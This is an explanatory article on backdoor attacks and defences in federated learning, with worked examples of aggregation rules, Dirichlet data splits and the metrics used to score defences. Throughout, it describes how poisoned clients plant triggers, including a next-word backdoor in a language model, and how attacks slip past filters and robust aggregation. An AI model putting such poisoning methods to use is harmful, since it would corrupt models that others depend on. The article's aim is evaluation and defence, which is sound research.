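# Measuring backdoor defences in federated learning: accuracy, attack success and the number of poisoned clients

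## What is a backdoor in federated learning, and what does a defence do?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, such as phone users or hospitals. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, coined the term. One of its examples is next-word prediction on phone keyboards, where the useful data is whatever people type, including passwords, and should not be collected in one place. The participants, or clients, train the model on their own data and send a central server only the resulting changes to the model.

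The server cannot see the clients' training data, so it has to accept changes to the model without checking them against that data. In a backdoor attack, someone who controls one or more clients submits changes that leave the shared model working normally on ordinary inputs but make it give an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A defence is anything the server or honest clients do to prevent this.

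### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server holds a global model *G<sub>t</sub>*, which is in effect a long list of numbers, its parameters. The server picks *m* clients at random (10 out of 100 is common in image experiments) and sends them *G<sub>t</sub>*. Each selected client *i* trains the model for a few passes over its own data, arrives at a local model *L<sub>i</sub>*, and returns the difference *L<sub>i</sub>* − *G<sub>t</sub>*, its update. The server then averages the updates and adds the result to the old model:

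$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i - G_t\right)$$

The factor η is the server's learning rate. At η = 1, the new global model is the average of the local models. This rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, the usual undefended baseline. The original version by McMahan and colleagues weights each client by the number of training examples it holds. Much of the backdoor literature uses equal weights instead. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, explains that a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence.

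To see what averaging does to an attack, follow a single parameter through one round with ten clients. Its current value is 0.500. Nine benign clients each return −0.020. The tenth is a poisoned client, which has trained on data containing the trigger, and it returns +0.400. With η = 1 the change is

(9 × (−0.020) + 0.400) / 10 = +0.022,

so the parameter ends the round at 0.522. The poisoned client's own model had it at 0.900, and the global model has moved about a twentieth of the way there. If the next round happens to draw ten benign clients that again send −0.020, the parameter drops to 0.502 and almost nothing of the attack remains.

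Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observed this dilution in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. When one client poisoned its training data and took part in one round, the model did not learn the backdoor at all. Their image experiments also used a small server learning rate, equivalent to η = 0.1 in the formula above, so each update had a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/10.

Dilution is weak protection, though. An attacker can magnify an update before sending it, and an attacker with several clients gets selected repeatedly. Benign clients hold few or no inputs with the trigger, so their training undoes the backdoor only incidentally, and the effects of small poisoned updates can accumulate. Dao and colleagues let an attacker control 10% of clients for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker used only a fixed pixel pattern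 in the poisoned clients' training images and did not magnify updates. The backdoor still worked on an average of 58.2% of test attempts over the last 30 rounds.

### Backdoors, triggers and the ordinary test

Backdoors in neural networks are older than backdoors in federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays an outside company to train a model and accepts it if it scores well enough on a private test set. They showed that a dishonest trainer could pass this check and still deliver a backdoored model. In their simplest experiment, the trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit. They tested all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09%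 of images with the pixel.

Gu and colleagues' street-sign experiment is closer to an attack that could hurt someone. The trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored model averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, and classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

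An ordinary test measures benign accuracy, the share of normal test inputs that the model classifies correctly. If no test input carries the trigger, the score does not reflect how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

Some triggers occur naturally, and even these have little effect on measured accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used "semantic" triggers, which are features already present in the scene, so the image needs no alteration. The triggers were green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a vertically striped wall, all of which the backdoored model was meant to label as birds. CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars. If they were spread evenly, about five would be among its 10,000 test images, and misclassifying all five would lower accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. In a second task, predicting the next word in Reddit comments, the trigger was the opening of a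 particular sentence and the target was the word the attacker wanted the model to suggest. Neither backdoor reduced accuracy on the main task.

A server in federated learning is in a worse position to detect a backdoor than the customer in *BadNets*. It usually does not know the trigger, so it has no test inputs containing it, and it cannot search the clients' training data for one. Some deployments also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update, so the server cannot examine individual updates either.

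### IID data, non-IID data and the Dirichlet split

Training data is independent and identically distributed (IID) across clients when each client holds a random sample of the whole. Real clients' data is non-IID, meaning that its distribution differs from client to client. People photograph different things and write in different ways, and some use an app far more than others.

Skewed client data can lower accuracy even without an attacker. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 honest clients. With five clients per round, the accuracy of plain FedAvg fell to around 35% as the data became more skewed, while a centrally trained model reached 86.0%. Low accuracy under a defence may therefore be due in large part to the data split, and only an undefended run on the same split can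 separate that effect from the defence's. Skewed data also makes honest updates differ more from one another, which makes a poisoned update harder to detect.

A few datasets come with natural divisions. FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, records who wrote each one, so each writer can serve as a client. CIFAR-10 has no such divisions, so researchers have to create them. They usually use the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of shares that add up to one. Its parameter α controls how even the shares are, from nearly everything in one or two entries when α is small to about the same amount in every entry when α is large.

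There are two common ways to divide the images among clients. Hsu and colleagues draw a mix of classes for each client, then fill it with a fixed number of images, 500 in their case. In the second method, the experimenter draws a list of shares for each class, one per client, and divides that class's images accordingly, so the total number of images per client varies too. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of backdoor defences under non-IID data, uses the second method.

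The table shows how the class-by-class recipe divides one class of CIFAR-10, such as the 5,000 training images of cats, among ten clients. Each row is a typical division calculated from the Dirichlet distribution, sorted from the client with the most images to the client with the fewest. Actual draws vary around these figures, and at α = 0.1 they vary a great deal.

| α | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
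|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,250 | 1,100 | 420 | 170 | 45 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2,050 | 1,100 | 700 | 470 | 300 | 190 | 110 | 55 | 20 | 5 |
| 100 | 573 | 547 | 531 | 518 | 506 | 494 | 482 | 469 | 453 | 427 |

Each of the other nine classes gets its own draw, so a different client is likely to receive the most images. At α = 100, every client gets roughly 500 images of each class, which is IID for practical purposes. At α = 0.5, a client typically has some images of nearly every class but only a few images of several classes. At α = 0.1, a given client has about a 62% chance of receiving fewer than 50 images of a given class, so on average it has at least 50 images of only about four classes.

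Published splits look much the same. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026), a paper on memory-efficient federated training, reports that at α = 0.1 the most common class made up 65.7% of a client's CIFAR-10 data on average, and that client sizes ran from 1,040 to 9,826 images. *Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency in Distributed and Federated Learning* (2025) reports that at α = 0.5 about 80% of a client's samples fell in four classes. *Visualize Label Distribution*, a tutorial for the open-source federated-learning toolkit Flower, gives a complete example, printing the counts for ten clients at α = 0.3. One client has 5,807 images, of which 3,409 are frogs and none are dogs or horses. The largest client holds 9,671 images and the smallest 1,105.

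The same α can produce different splits depending on the number of clients. *Orchestra* (2022), a paper on federated learning without labels, reports an average of 6.25 CIFAR-10 classes per client at α = 0.1 with ten clients, but 4.69 with a hundred. A bigger problem is that papers define α differently. Hsu and colleagues write the distribution as Dir(α**p**), where **p** is the overall mix of classes, so each of ten equally common classes has a parameter of α/10. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) describes the same technique with α itself as the parameter for every label. Taken literally, α = 1 in Hsu and colleagues' notation is then α = 0.1 in the *Field Guide*'s. The partitioner documented in Flower's *flwr datasets.partitioner.DirichletPartitioner* also affects the split, because it draws again whenever a client would receive fewer than a set minimum of samples (ten by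 default) and so discards the most extreme splits.

### Where a defence can act

Dao and colleagues sort defences by the point in the round at which they intervene.

- During local training, honest clients can follow a protocol that makes a backdoor harder to plant. In FL-WBC they perturb the parameters where an attack would have most effect; under local differential privacy they add noise to their updates before sending them.
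- Before aggregation, the server can filter out suspicious updates. FLAME groups the updates by similarity and drops the outliers, and FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its history and flags clients that depart from the prediction.
- At aggregation, the server can replace the average with a robust rule. The median takes the middle value of each parameter, and Krum keeps the update that lies closest to the others.
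- After aggregation, the server can try to repair the model. WeakDP adds a little random noise to it, while fine-pruning removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate and then retrains the rest.

Other papers classify defences differently. *FAROS* (2026), which proposes its own defence, uses three groups, none of which covers local training. Ye and colleagues divide server-side defences into detection before aggregation and repair after it.

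The categories of defence have different server requirements. Filtering requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. Dao and colleagues assume a server with full visibility. Fine-pruning requires clean data on the server, but federated learning exists largely because such data is hard to collect.

The example with ten clients also shows why defences tend to have a drawback. The median of the ten updates is −0.020, so the poisoned client's +0.400 has no effect. But if the tenth client were honest and the only one with pictures of frogs, its update might look just as odd, and the median would discard it too.

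### Two ways to fail

A defence can therefore fail by letting the backdoor in or by making the model less accurate, and a test for one failure can miss the other. Dao and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch under several aggregation rules with no attacker present. FedAvg reached 74.8% accuracy and the median 54.1%. Robust learning rate (RLR), which adjusts or reverses the server's step on each parameter according to how far the clients agree on its direction, reached 27.9%. FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble one another, reached 10.2%. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, the poisoned clients attacked in a single round with magnified updates. There, RLR held the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label) to 0.0%.

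Either failure may also show up only under some conditions. Krum let the backdoor through 75.8% of the time against that single-round attack, but only 5.1% of the time against poisoned clients selected at random over 300 rounds. The trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging, showed the opposite pattern, with 0.8% against the single-round attack and 82.6% over 300 rounds. RLR's attack success rate in the 300-round experiment averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but reached 100% at some point in the run. A defence can also rely on knowing the number of attackers. For Multi-Krum, a variant that keeps several updates, the benchmark gave the server the true number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. Ye and colleagues tested detection methods under six kinds of non-IID data and found that performance degraded significantly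 when clients' data differed. A benign accuracy and an attack success rate therefore describe a defence at one number of poisoned clients, one stage of training and one division of the data, and the defence may fail under other conditions.

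## What do benign accuracy, attack success rate and robust accuracy each measure?

Each of the three measures is a fraction of a test set. They differ in which images enter the count and which answer scores a hit. Let *D* be the test set, a list of images *x* with true labels *y*, and let *f*(*x*) be the label the model gives to *x*. *T*(*x*) is the same image with the trigger added, τ is the label the attacker wants, and *D*′ is the test set without the images that truly belong to class τ. The symbol **1**[ ] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Then

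$$\text{benign accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D'}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x))=\tau]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D'}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x))=y]$$

Take an invented test set of 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and a backdoor with the target label "bird". The model labels 870 of the untouched images correctly, so its benign accuracy is 87.0%. With the trigger added to every image, the counts look like this:

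| Triggered images | Total | Labelled "bird" | Given their true label | Given some other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not birds | 900 | 270 | 540 | 90 |
| Birds | 100 | 96 | 96 (the same images) | 4 |

The ASR is 270/900 = 30.0% and the robust accuracy is 540/900 = 60.0%.

### Why the target class has to stay out

If the model calls a triggered image of a bird a bird, that isn't evidence of a backdoor, since a model without one would give the same answer. Including the bird images would raise the ASR to 366/1,000 = 36.6%. The distortion is proportionally larger when the ASR is low. Suppose a model without a backdoor calls 9 of the 900 other images birds and recognises 88 of the 100 real birds. Its ASR is 9/900 = 1.0%, but including the real birds raises it to 97/1,000 = 9.7%. A defence that had removed the backdoor completely would then seem to have left it working on almost a tenth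 of the images.

Careful experimenters therefore exclude the target class when measuring ASR. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) adds the trigger only to test images from other classes. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, a set of federated experiments on recognising sketches, calculate ASR on the 4,500 of their 5,000 test images outside the target class. Published definitions are often looser. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, define ASR as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs, without specifying whether inputs from the target class count.

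The denominator can change in other ways too. For backdoors meant to work on only one source class, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) divides by the 1,000 test images of that class. *SAGE* (2026) tests a method for cleaning training data against attacks that aim at a single image and use no trigger, so an ASR of 15% means that the attack succeeded in 15% of the trials. These figures can't be treated as shares of all non-target images.

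Benign accuracy has a simpler denominator, but its value depends on which images are counted. Perifanis and Pavlidis report that 79.8% of the images in their federated evaluation set had already been used to train the starting model. This overlap is harmless when comparing federated runs, as they point out, but their 97.6% accuracy is not a reliable estimate of performance on new sketches.

### Robust accuracy is not 1 minus ASR

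In the invented example, ASR and robust accuracy add up to 90%. The other 10% are triggered images that got a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted, such as a truck labelled "ship". This group is small when the model is good, but it can be the largest of the three when the model is damaged.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023) provide real figures in *Lockdown*. Their defence confines each client's training to part of the model's parameters, and at the end the server deletes the parameters that too few clients used. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients and α = 0.5. Four of the clients were poisoned, and half of each one's data carried the trigger. The last column of the table is 100 minus the sum of ASR and robust accuracy.

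| Defence | Benign accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Other wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (none) | 88.8 | 86.4 | 13.0 | 0.6 |
| RLR | 72.9 | 29.5 | 51.4 | 19.1 |
| Krum | 43.4 | 11.1 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| Lockdown | 86.1 | 3.4 | 82.2 | 14.4 |

Under Krum, half of the triggered images got a label that was neither the attacker's nor the correct one, because the model was bad at classifying images in general. ASR doesn't count these errors, so Krum looks like a decent defence on ASR alone. Similarly, a model that labelled every image "frog" would have an ASR of 0% for any other target label.

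Abad and colleagues saw the same thing in centrally trained models. Against Narcissus, an attack that leaves the training labels correct, two defences achieved very low ASR on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 but cut clean accuracy to single digits. Such losses are easy to miss because many evaluations omit clean accuracy. In their survey, they found ASR reported for about 65% of defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39% respectively.

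Robust accuracy reveals this failure because a ruined model cannot score well on it. Even a model trained without poisoned data will score below 100%. Huang and colleagues' undefended model, trained on no poisoned data, scored 89.0% on ordinary images and 85.9% on triggered ones. The scores may differ because the trigger covers part of the picture and because the two sets of images are slightly different.

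### "Backdoor accuracy" has two opposite meanings

Ye and colleagues use "backdoor accuracy" to mean ASR, the share of triggered samples that receive the attacker's label. A defender wants this to be low, so a score of 82% means the defence failed. Huang and colleagues use the same term for robust accuracy, the share of triggered samples that receive their original label. A defender wants this to be high, so the same score means the defence succeeded.

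The second paper's code matches its text. According to the README of the *Lockdown* repository, the program tests benign accuracy, ASR and backdoor accuracy separately in every round, and logs backdoor accuracy as "Clean Poison accuracy". But *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* uses a nearly identical name, "poison test accuracy", for ASR.

Huang and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.3% and a backdoor accuracy of 0.7% under RFA, another robust aggregation rule, with evenly split data and the trigger in 80% of each poisoned client's data. The two figures sum to 100%, as they should if they cover the same images. The target class, horses, must have been left out, because nearly all triggered horses would have counted as correct and backdoor accuracy could not have fallen much below 10%.

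### The floor under an attack success rate

A model that no one has attacked still misclassifies some inputs as the attacker's target label, and these errors count towards the attack success rate (ASR). *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* measured this baseline by training a model on clean labels and testing it on images with the trigger. The model classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. An ASR of 6% would therefore be strong evidence of a truck-to-deer backdoor but no evidence of a dog-to-cat one.

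The floor also depends on the defence. In Huang and colleagues' uneven split, without any poisoned data, ASR was 1.7% under FedAvg and 10.0% under Krum, so Krum's 11.1% under attack is almost entirely ordinary error. When the poisoned clients put the trigger on only 5% of their data, Krum's ASR was 5.2%, lower than with no attack. This is presumably variation between training runs, and it suggests that a gap of a few points means little for a model this inaccurate.

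Some triggers have a far higher baseline ASR. Dao and colleagues tested attacks that optimise the trigger instead of using a fixed pattern. One of them, IBA, trains a separate network to generate the trigger, using the current global model as a guide. They saw ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. They attribute this to the optimised trigger acting as a universal adversarial perturbation, a change that pushes many different images towards one class by exploiting features the model learned from clean data.

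If the floor is 60%, a server that blocked every poisoned update would still face an ASR of about 60%, and if an attack reached 70%, only 10 points would be due to poisoning. Readers should therefore compare an ASR with that of a clean model given the same trigger. Ideally, the clean model is trained under the same defence and on the same data split, and the attacker can optimise the trigger against it too. Perifanis and Pavlidis do part of this by reporting the ASR with zero attackers as a background rate.

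The trigger must also be able to occur in a real input. Dao and colleagues found that most attack code adds the trigger after normalisation, which rescales pixel values before an image enters the network. A real attacker can only alter the image itself. The official code for A3FL, another attack with an optimised trigger, allowed values from −2 to 2 when only 0 to 1 was possible. When Dao and colleagues corrected this, the attack became significantly weaker.

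### Two senses of robustness

The "robust" in "robust accuracy" means that the model answers correctly when the trigger is present. Papers also call a defence robust when it still works as conditions change, for example with more poisoned data or a more uneven split of data across clients. A defence can have either property without the other.

In Huang and colleagues' uneven split, Krum is robust only in the sense that its ASR stays low as the attack changes. As the share of triggered data on poisoned clients rose from 5% to 80%, its ASR never exceeded 11.1%, but its robust accuracy never exceeded 40.7%. RLR did well on both measures in one setting, but its ASR rose when the conditions changed. With evenly split data and half of the poisoned clients' data carrying the trigger, it had 81.7% robust accuracy and an ASR of 4.3%. The ASR rose to 25.1% when the triggered share increased to 80%,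 and to 29.5% when the share stayed at half but the data was split unevenly. The term "robust aggregation" names a family of methods and does not imply high robust accuracy or an ASR that stays low.

### Measures of detection

Defences that filter updates also invite a more direct test, which is whether they flag the right clients. Call a flagged poisoned update a true positive (TP) and a missed one a false negative (FN). A benign update is a false positive (FP) if the defence flags it and a true negative (TN) if not. The usual measures are:

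$$\text{TPR} = \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

TPR and TNR stand for true positive rate and true negative rate. The false positive rate is 1 − TNR.

Suppose a server receives 1,000 updates, of which 100 are poisoned, and flags 90 of the poisoned ones and 180 of the benign ones. TPR is 90%, TNR is 80% and precision is 90/270 = 33.3%. If 300 of the 1,000 updates were poisoned, the same TPR and TNR would give a precision of 270/410 = 65.9%. Precision therefore rises with the share of poisoned updates even when the detector gets no better, so comparing it between papers with different malicious fractions is a mistake. Names also vary between papers. *SAGE* uses "false-positive rate among removed examples" for the benign share of everything removed, which is 1 − precision.

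Good detection often lowers ASR. Ye and colleagues found that a TPR above 95% generally meant a successful defence, and their default settings suggest why it has to be so high. With 25 clients per round and 30% of all clients poisoned, a round contains 7.5 poisoned updates on average. At a TPR of 50%, nearly four of them get through per round, compared with about one every three rounds at 95%. FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server computes from its own clean data, had a TPR of roughly 45% to 55% when data was unevenly distributed across clients, and ASR stayed above 92%.

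But a defence can detect nearly all poisoned updates and still leave ASR high. Dao and colleagues tested BackdoorIndicator, which adds its own task to the global model and uses it to spot poisoned updates. Against IBA on CIFAR-10, its recall was 99.3%, yet ASR was 100%. The updates it missed probably don't explain this, because with similar recall it held ASR to 2.1% against an attack that splits a fixed trigger among several clients. More likely, IBA's optimised trigger needed very little poisoning to work.

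The recall is also less impressive than it looks. With 10 of 100 clients poisoned and ten selected at random each round, rounds with at least one poisoned client have about 1.5 on average. A detector that flagged every update in those rounds would have 100% recall and about 15% precision, and BackdoorIndicator's precision was 13.5%. In rounds without attackers, it flagged 99.1% of updates, and accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 70.7% to 74.1% for the other five detectors.

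ASR can also be low when detection is poor or absent. On FEMNIST, the split-trigger attack reached an ASR of only 0.2% under plain FedAvg, so any detector tested there would appear to work. FLAME adds noise to the combined model after filtering, which weakens the backdoor whether or not the filter caught any malicious clients. ASR can also stay high for a while after detection starts working. FLDetector needs several rounds of history before it can act, and by then the model has learned the backdoor. Ye and colleagues judged FLDetector by TPR because its ASR fell only gradually once detection began.

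### Turning several numbers into one verdict

Which defence ranks best depends on how the measures are combined. Ye and colleagues count a defence as successful if ASR is below 20% and accuracy on the main task falls by no more than 3% (presumably percentage points) compared with FedAvg. Other papers average the measures. Another option is a Pareto comparison, which rejects a defence only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

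Here are four invented defences. The average is of benign accuracy and 100 − ASR, so that higher is better for both.

| | Benign accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Meets the threshold? | Average | Survives the Pareto comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.0 | 95 | no | 47.5 | yes |
| A | 88.0 | 18 | yes | 85.0 | yes |
| B | 84.0 | 2 | no | 91.0 | yes |
| C | 89.5 | 24 | no | 82.8 | yes |
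| D | 83.0 | 5 | no | 89.0 | no, B is better on both |

Under the threshold rule, only A succeeds. Ranked by the average, A comes third, behind B and even D, which no one should choose when B is available.

The threshold rule is easy to apply and fails any defence that lowers ASR by ruining the model. But it treats C, which missed by four points, the same as no defence at all. It also counts A as a success although nearly one in five triggered images still gets the attacker's label, which would be a serious risk if the images were stop signs. The result also depends on the strength of the attack. Against the split-trigger attack on FEMNIST, FedAvg would pass with no defence, while every defence that only filters updates would fail against an optimised trigger with a floor of 60%.

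An average of accuracy and ASR depends on how the two are weighted, and authors rarely justify their weights. Equal weights mean that one point of accuracy is worth one point of ASR. In the table, B has the best average when a point of accuracy is worth less than four points of ASR, and C has the best when it is worth more. At exactly four, A, B and C tie, so A, the threshold rule's choice, never has the best average alone.

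*Batman*, a paper proposing an attack, ranks attacks by the plain average of ASR and accuracy, both of which an attacker wants high. On the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST, an older attack had a higher ASR than the new one under all four aggregation rules tested, by 12 points under one rule and slightly under the other three. Under those three, the new attack had the higher average because its accuracy was higher by less than one point. The paper also gives one wrong average, printing 89.44 instead of 94.61 for an ASR of 99.78% and an accuracy of 89.44%.

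A Pareto comparison doesn't require an exchange rate between accuracy and attack success, but it rarely identifies a single best option. In the table it eliminates only D. "No defence" remains because nothing else matches its accuracy, and the same will happen in any experiment where every defence lowers accuracy. Adding robust accuracy as another measure would tend to eliminate fewer options. For example, D would remain if it gave more triggered images their true label than B did.

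## How much accuracy does a defence give up to stop a backdoor?

Industry has not adopted some of the classic defences because they lower accuracy, according to *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), a paper that proposes a backdoor attack. In its experiments, Krum, Multi-Krum and the median all noticeably lowered accuracy on the main task. The trimmed mean lowered it less, but it was also the defence that the unmodified attack got past.

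Newer measurements show that giving up more accuracy does not always bring better protection. *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) tested four defences in the same experiment. One cut the attack success rate by 66 percentage points with no loss of accuracy, while another lost four points of accuracy and protected the model less well. Much of the difference comes from what each defence does to honest updates.

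### Discarding, shortening and adding noise

Krum relies on honest updates lying close together. Let *u<sub>i</sub>* be the update from client *i*, and suppose the server receives *n* updates and expects at most *f* of them to be malicious. It scores each update by its squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, *N*(*i*):

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2$$

The server then applies only the update with the lowest score. With ten clients per round, this discards nine clients' training and moves the model towards the remaining client's data. Multi-Krum discards less because it averages several low-scoring updates, typically *n* − *f* of them.

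A one-parameter model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose five clients send updates and *f* = 1, so each score uses two neighbours. Three ordinary clients send 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15. A fourth honest client, the only one with pictures of frogs, sends 0.40. The poisoned client sends 0.18.

| Client | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.0029 |
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.0013 |
| Ordinary | 0.15 | 0.0018 |
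| Honest, with frogs | 0.40 | 0.1109 |
| Poisoned | 0.18 | 0.0045 |

Krum keeps only the 0.12. Multi-Krum discards one update here, and it discards the frogs and keeps the poison.

Clipping with noise makes no attempt to find the attacker. The server chooses a maximum length *C* and shortens any update that exceeds it:

$$\tilde{u}_i=u_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\right)$$

The defence also adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. Clipping limits how far one client can pull the model in a round, and the noise is meant to mask any small changes the attacker still makes. Both also affect honest clients. Lian and colleagues set the clipping threshold *C* to the median length of honest updates in attack-free training, so about half of honest updates were long enough to be shortened.

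FLAME combines filtering, clipping and noise. It groups updates by direction and keeps a cluster only if it contains more than half of the updates. It shortens the longer updates to the median length, averages those it kept and adds noise in proportion to that median. An honest client with unusual data can therefore lose its whole update, and clipping and noise still affect the others. In Lian and colleagues' implementation, a round with no majority cluster leaves the model unchanged.

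### Comparing directions

In FLTrust, the server computes an update *u*<sub>0</sub> from its own clean data. It weights each client by the cosine of the angle between the client's update and its own, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Negative values count as zero. It also rescales every client's update to the length of *u*<sub>0</sub>:

$$w_i=\max\left(0,\cos(u_i,u_0)\right) \qquad \text{step}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

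When a defence uses the server's own data to weight clients, accuracy depends on how well that data represents the clients' data. For example, if the server has no images of frogs, a client that has them may get little weight.

RLR works on one parameter at a time and looks only at signs. For parameter *j*, the server adds +1 for each client that wants to raise it and −1 for each that wants to lower it. If the total is far enough from zero, the server takes the normal step. Otherwise it takes the same step backwards:

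$$\eta_j=\begin{cases}+\eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(u_{i,j})\right|\geq\theta\\[4pt]-\eta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The defence assumes that a few poisoned clients will push the backdoor's parameters in a direction that the majority doesn't share. But honest clients also disagree with each other. Suppose there are ten honest clients and θ = 6. Seven send +0.020 for some parameter and three send −0.010. The average is +0.011, but the signs add up to only 4, which is below θ, so the server reverses the update and moves the parameter by −0.011. At this threshold, at least eight clients have to agree before the server follows them, which is hard to reach when each client holds a different mix of classes.

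### Lockdown: restricting what a client can touch

Pruning a finished model is another way to remove a backdoor, but it seems to work badly in federated learning. Huang and colleagues tried a method that removes the channels (groups of parameters that respond to one feature) whose output can change most when the input changes slightly. In a federated model, all the channels had similar values on this measure, so it did not identify the ones that carried the backdoor. Reducing ASR to around 30% required so much pruning that accuracy fell by about 35 points.

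They designed Lockdown to keep the backdoor separate from the start. Each client has a mask, a list of zeros and ones *m<sub>i,j</sub>* marking the parameters *j* that it may train. After training in a round, it drops the smallest parameters from the mask. At the start of the next round it adds the same number of new ones, choosing those that its own data would change most. When training ends, the server counts how many of the *M* clients' masks include each parameter:

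$$\text{keep parameter } j \text{ if } \sum_{i=1}^{M} m_{i,j}\geq\theta, \text{ otherwise set it to } 0$$

Parameters that only recognise the trigger don't help honest clients, so few of their masks should contain them. With 40 clients, four of them poisoned, any threshold above four would delete a parameter that only the attackers use. It would also delete one that only four honest clients use, perhaps for a class that no other client has, which lowers accuracy. The model also loses accuracy because at least three-quarters of its parameters are removed.

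On the uneven split in the previous section's table, Lockdown cut ASR by 83.0 points and lost only 2.7 points of benign accuracy. Krum cut ASR by 75.3 points and lost 45.4 points of accuracy, while RLR cut ASR by 56.9 and lost 15.9. Huang and colleagues' introduction gives different figures for these two defences. There, Krum cut ASR by 86.1 points and lost 43.6 points of accuracy, while RLR cut ASR by only 14.2 and lost 16.2. The reported ASR reduction for RLR therefore differs by a factor of four within one paper, although the accuracy loss barely changes. Lockdown's figures agree in both places, and its trade-off is far better than either rival's on both sets of figures.

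Lockdown's designers produced this result in 2023. Lian and colleagues didn't test Lockdown, so we have no comparison with FLTrust or FLAME under that study's conditions.

### Four defences in one experiment

Lian and colleagues mainly studied whether attackers gain anything by dividing a trigger among themselves, and found that adding attackers mattered much more. They also ran the attacks against Multi-Krum, clipping with noise, FLAME and FLTrust, so their data are useful for comparing defences. They split the data among 100 clients at α = 0.5, and the server sampled ten clients per round. Four clients were poisoned. During a 200-round attack window, the server sampled them like any other client, and they did not magnify their updates. Training started from a model that honest clients had already trained. Lian and colleagues repeated every setting with five random seeds.

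The table gives the CIFAR-10 averages at the end of the attack window, when all four attackers used the full trigger. The figures without a defence come from repeat runs with the same seeds.

| Defence | Benign accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Poisoned updates admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 87.0 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 84.5 | 9.4 | 5 |
| FLTrust | 86.5 | 20.6 | 64 |
| Clipping with noise | 86.6 | 71.5 | 100 |
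| FLAME | 81.5 | 27.7 | 22 |

Multi-Krum and FLTrust both had higher accuracy and lower ASR than FLAME, so on these two measures there is no reason to choose FLAME at the setting tested. The same is true of using no defence, since FLTrust and clipping with noise both had higher accuracy and lower ASR, although their lead in accuracy is less than a point and could easily be chance.

Multi-Krum, FLTrust and clipping with noise are the Pareto-optimal defences in this comparison. FLTrust was 2.0 points more accurate than Multi-Krum, but its ASR was 11.2 points higher. FLTrust is the better choice of the two for someone who would accept more than about 5.6 points of ASR to gain one point of accuracy. Clipping with noise is Pareto-optimal only because it was 0.15 points more accurate than FLTrust, a difference of 15 test images in 10,000, and its ASR was 51 points higher than FLTrust's.

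FLTrust's position depends on clean data on the server (100 images here), which the other defences don't need. Dao and colleagues object that this contradicts the privacy guarantee of federated learning. That seems too strong to me if the operator can collect a hundred images of its own without taking data from anyone's phone. It is harder to make those images resemble client data, which the operator isn't allowed to see. An operator without such images has to choose between Multi-Krum and clipping with noise. Of those two, the defence with 2.2 points less accuracy also has an ASR 62 points lower.

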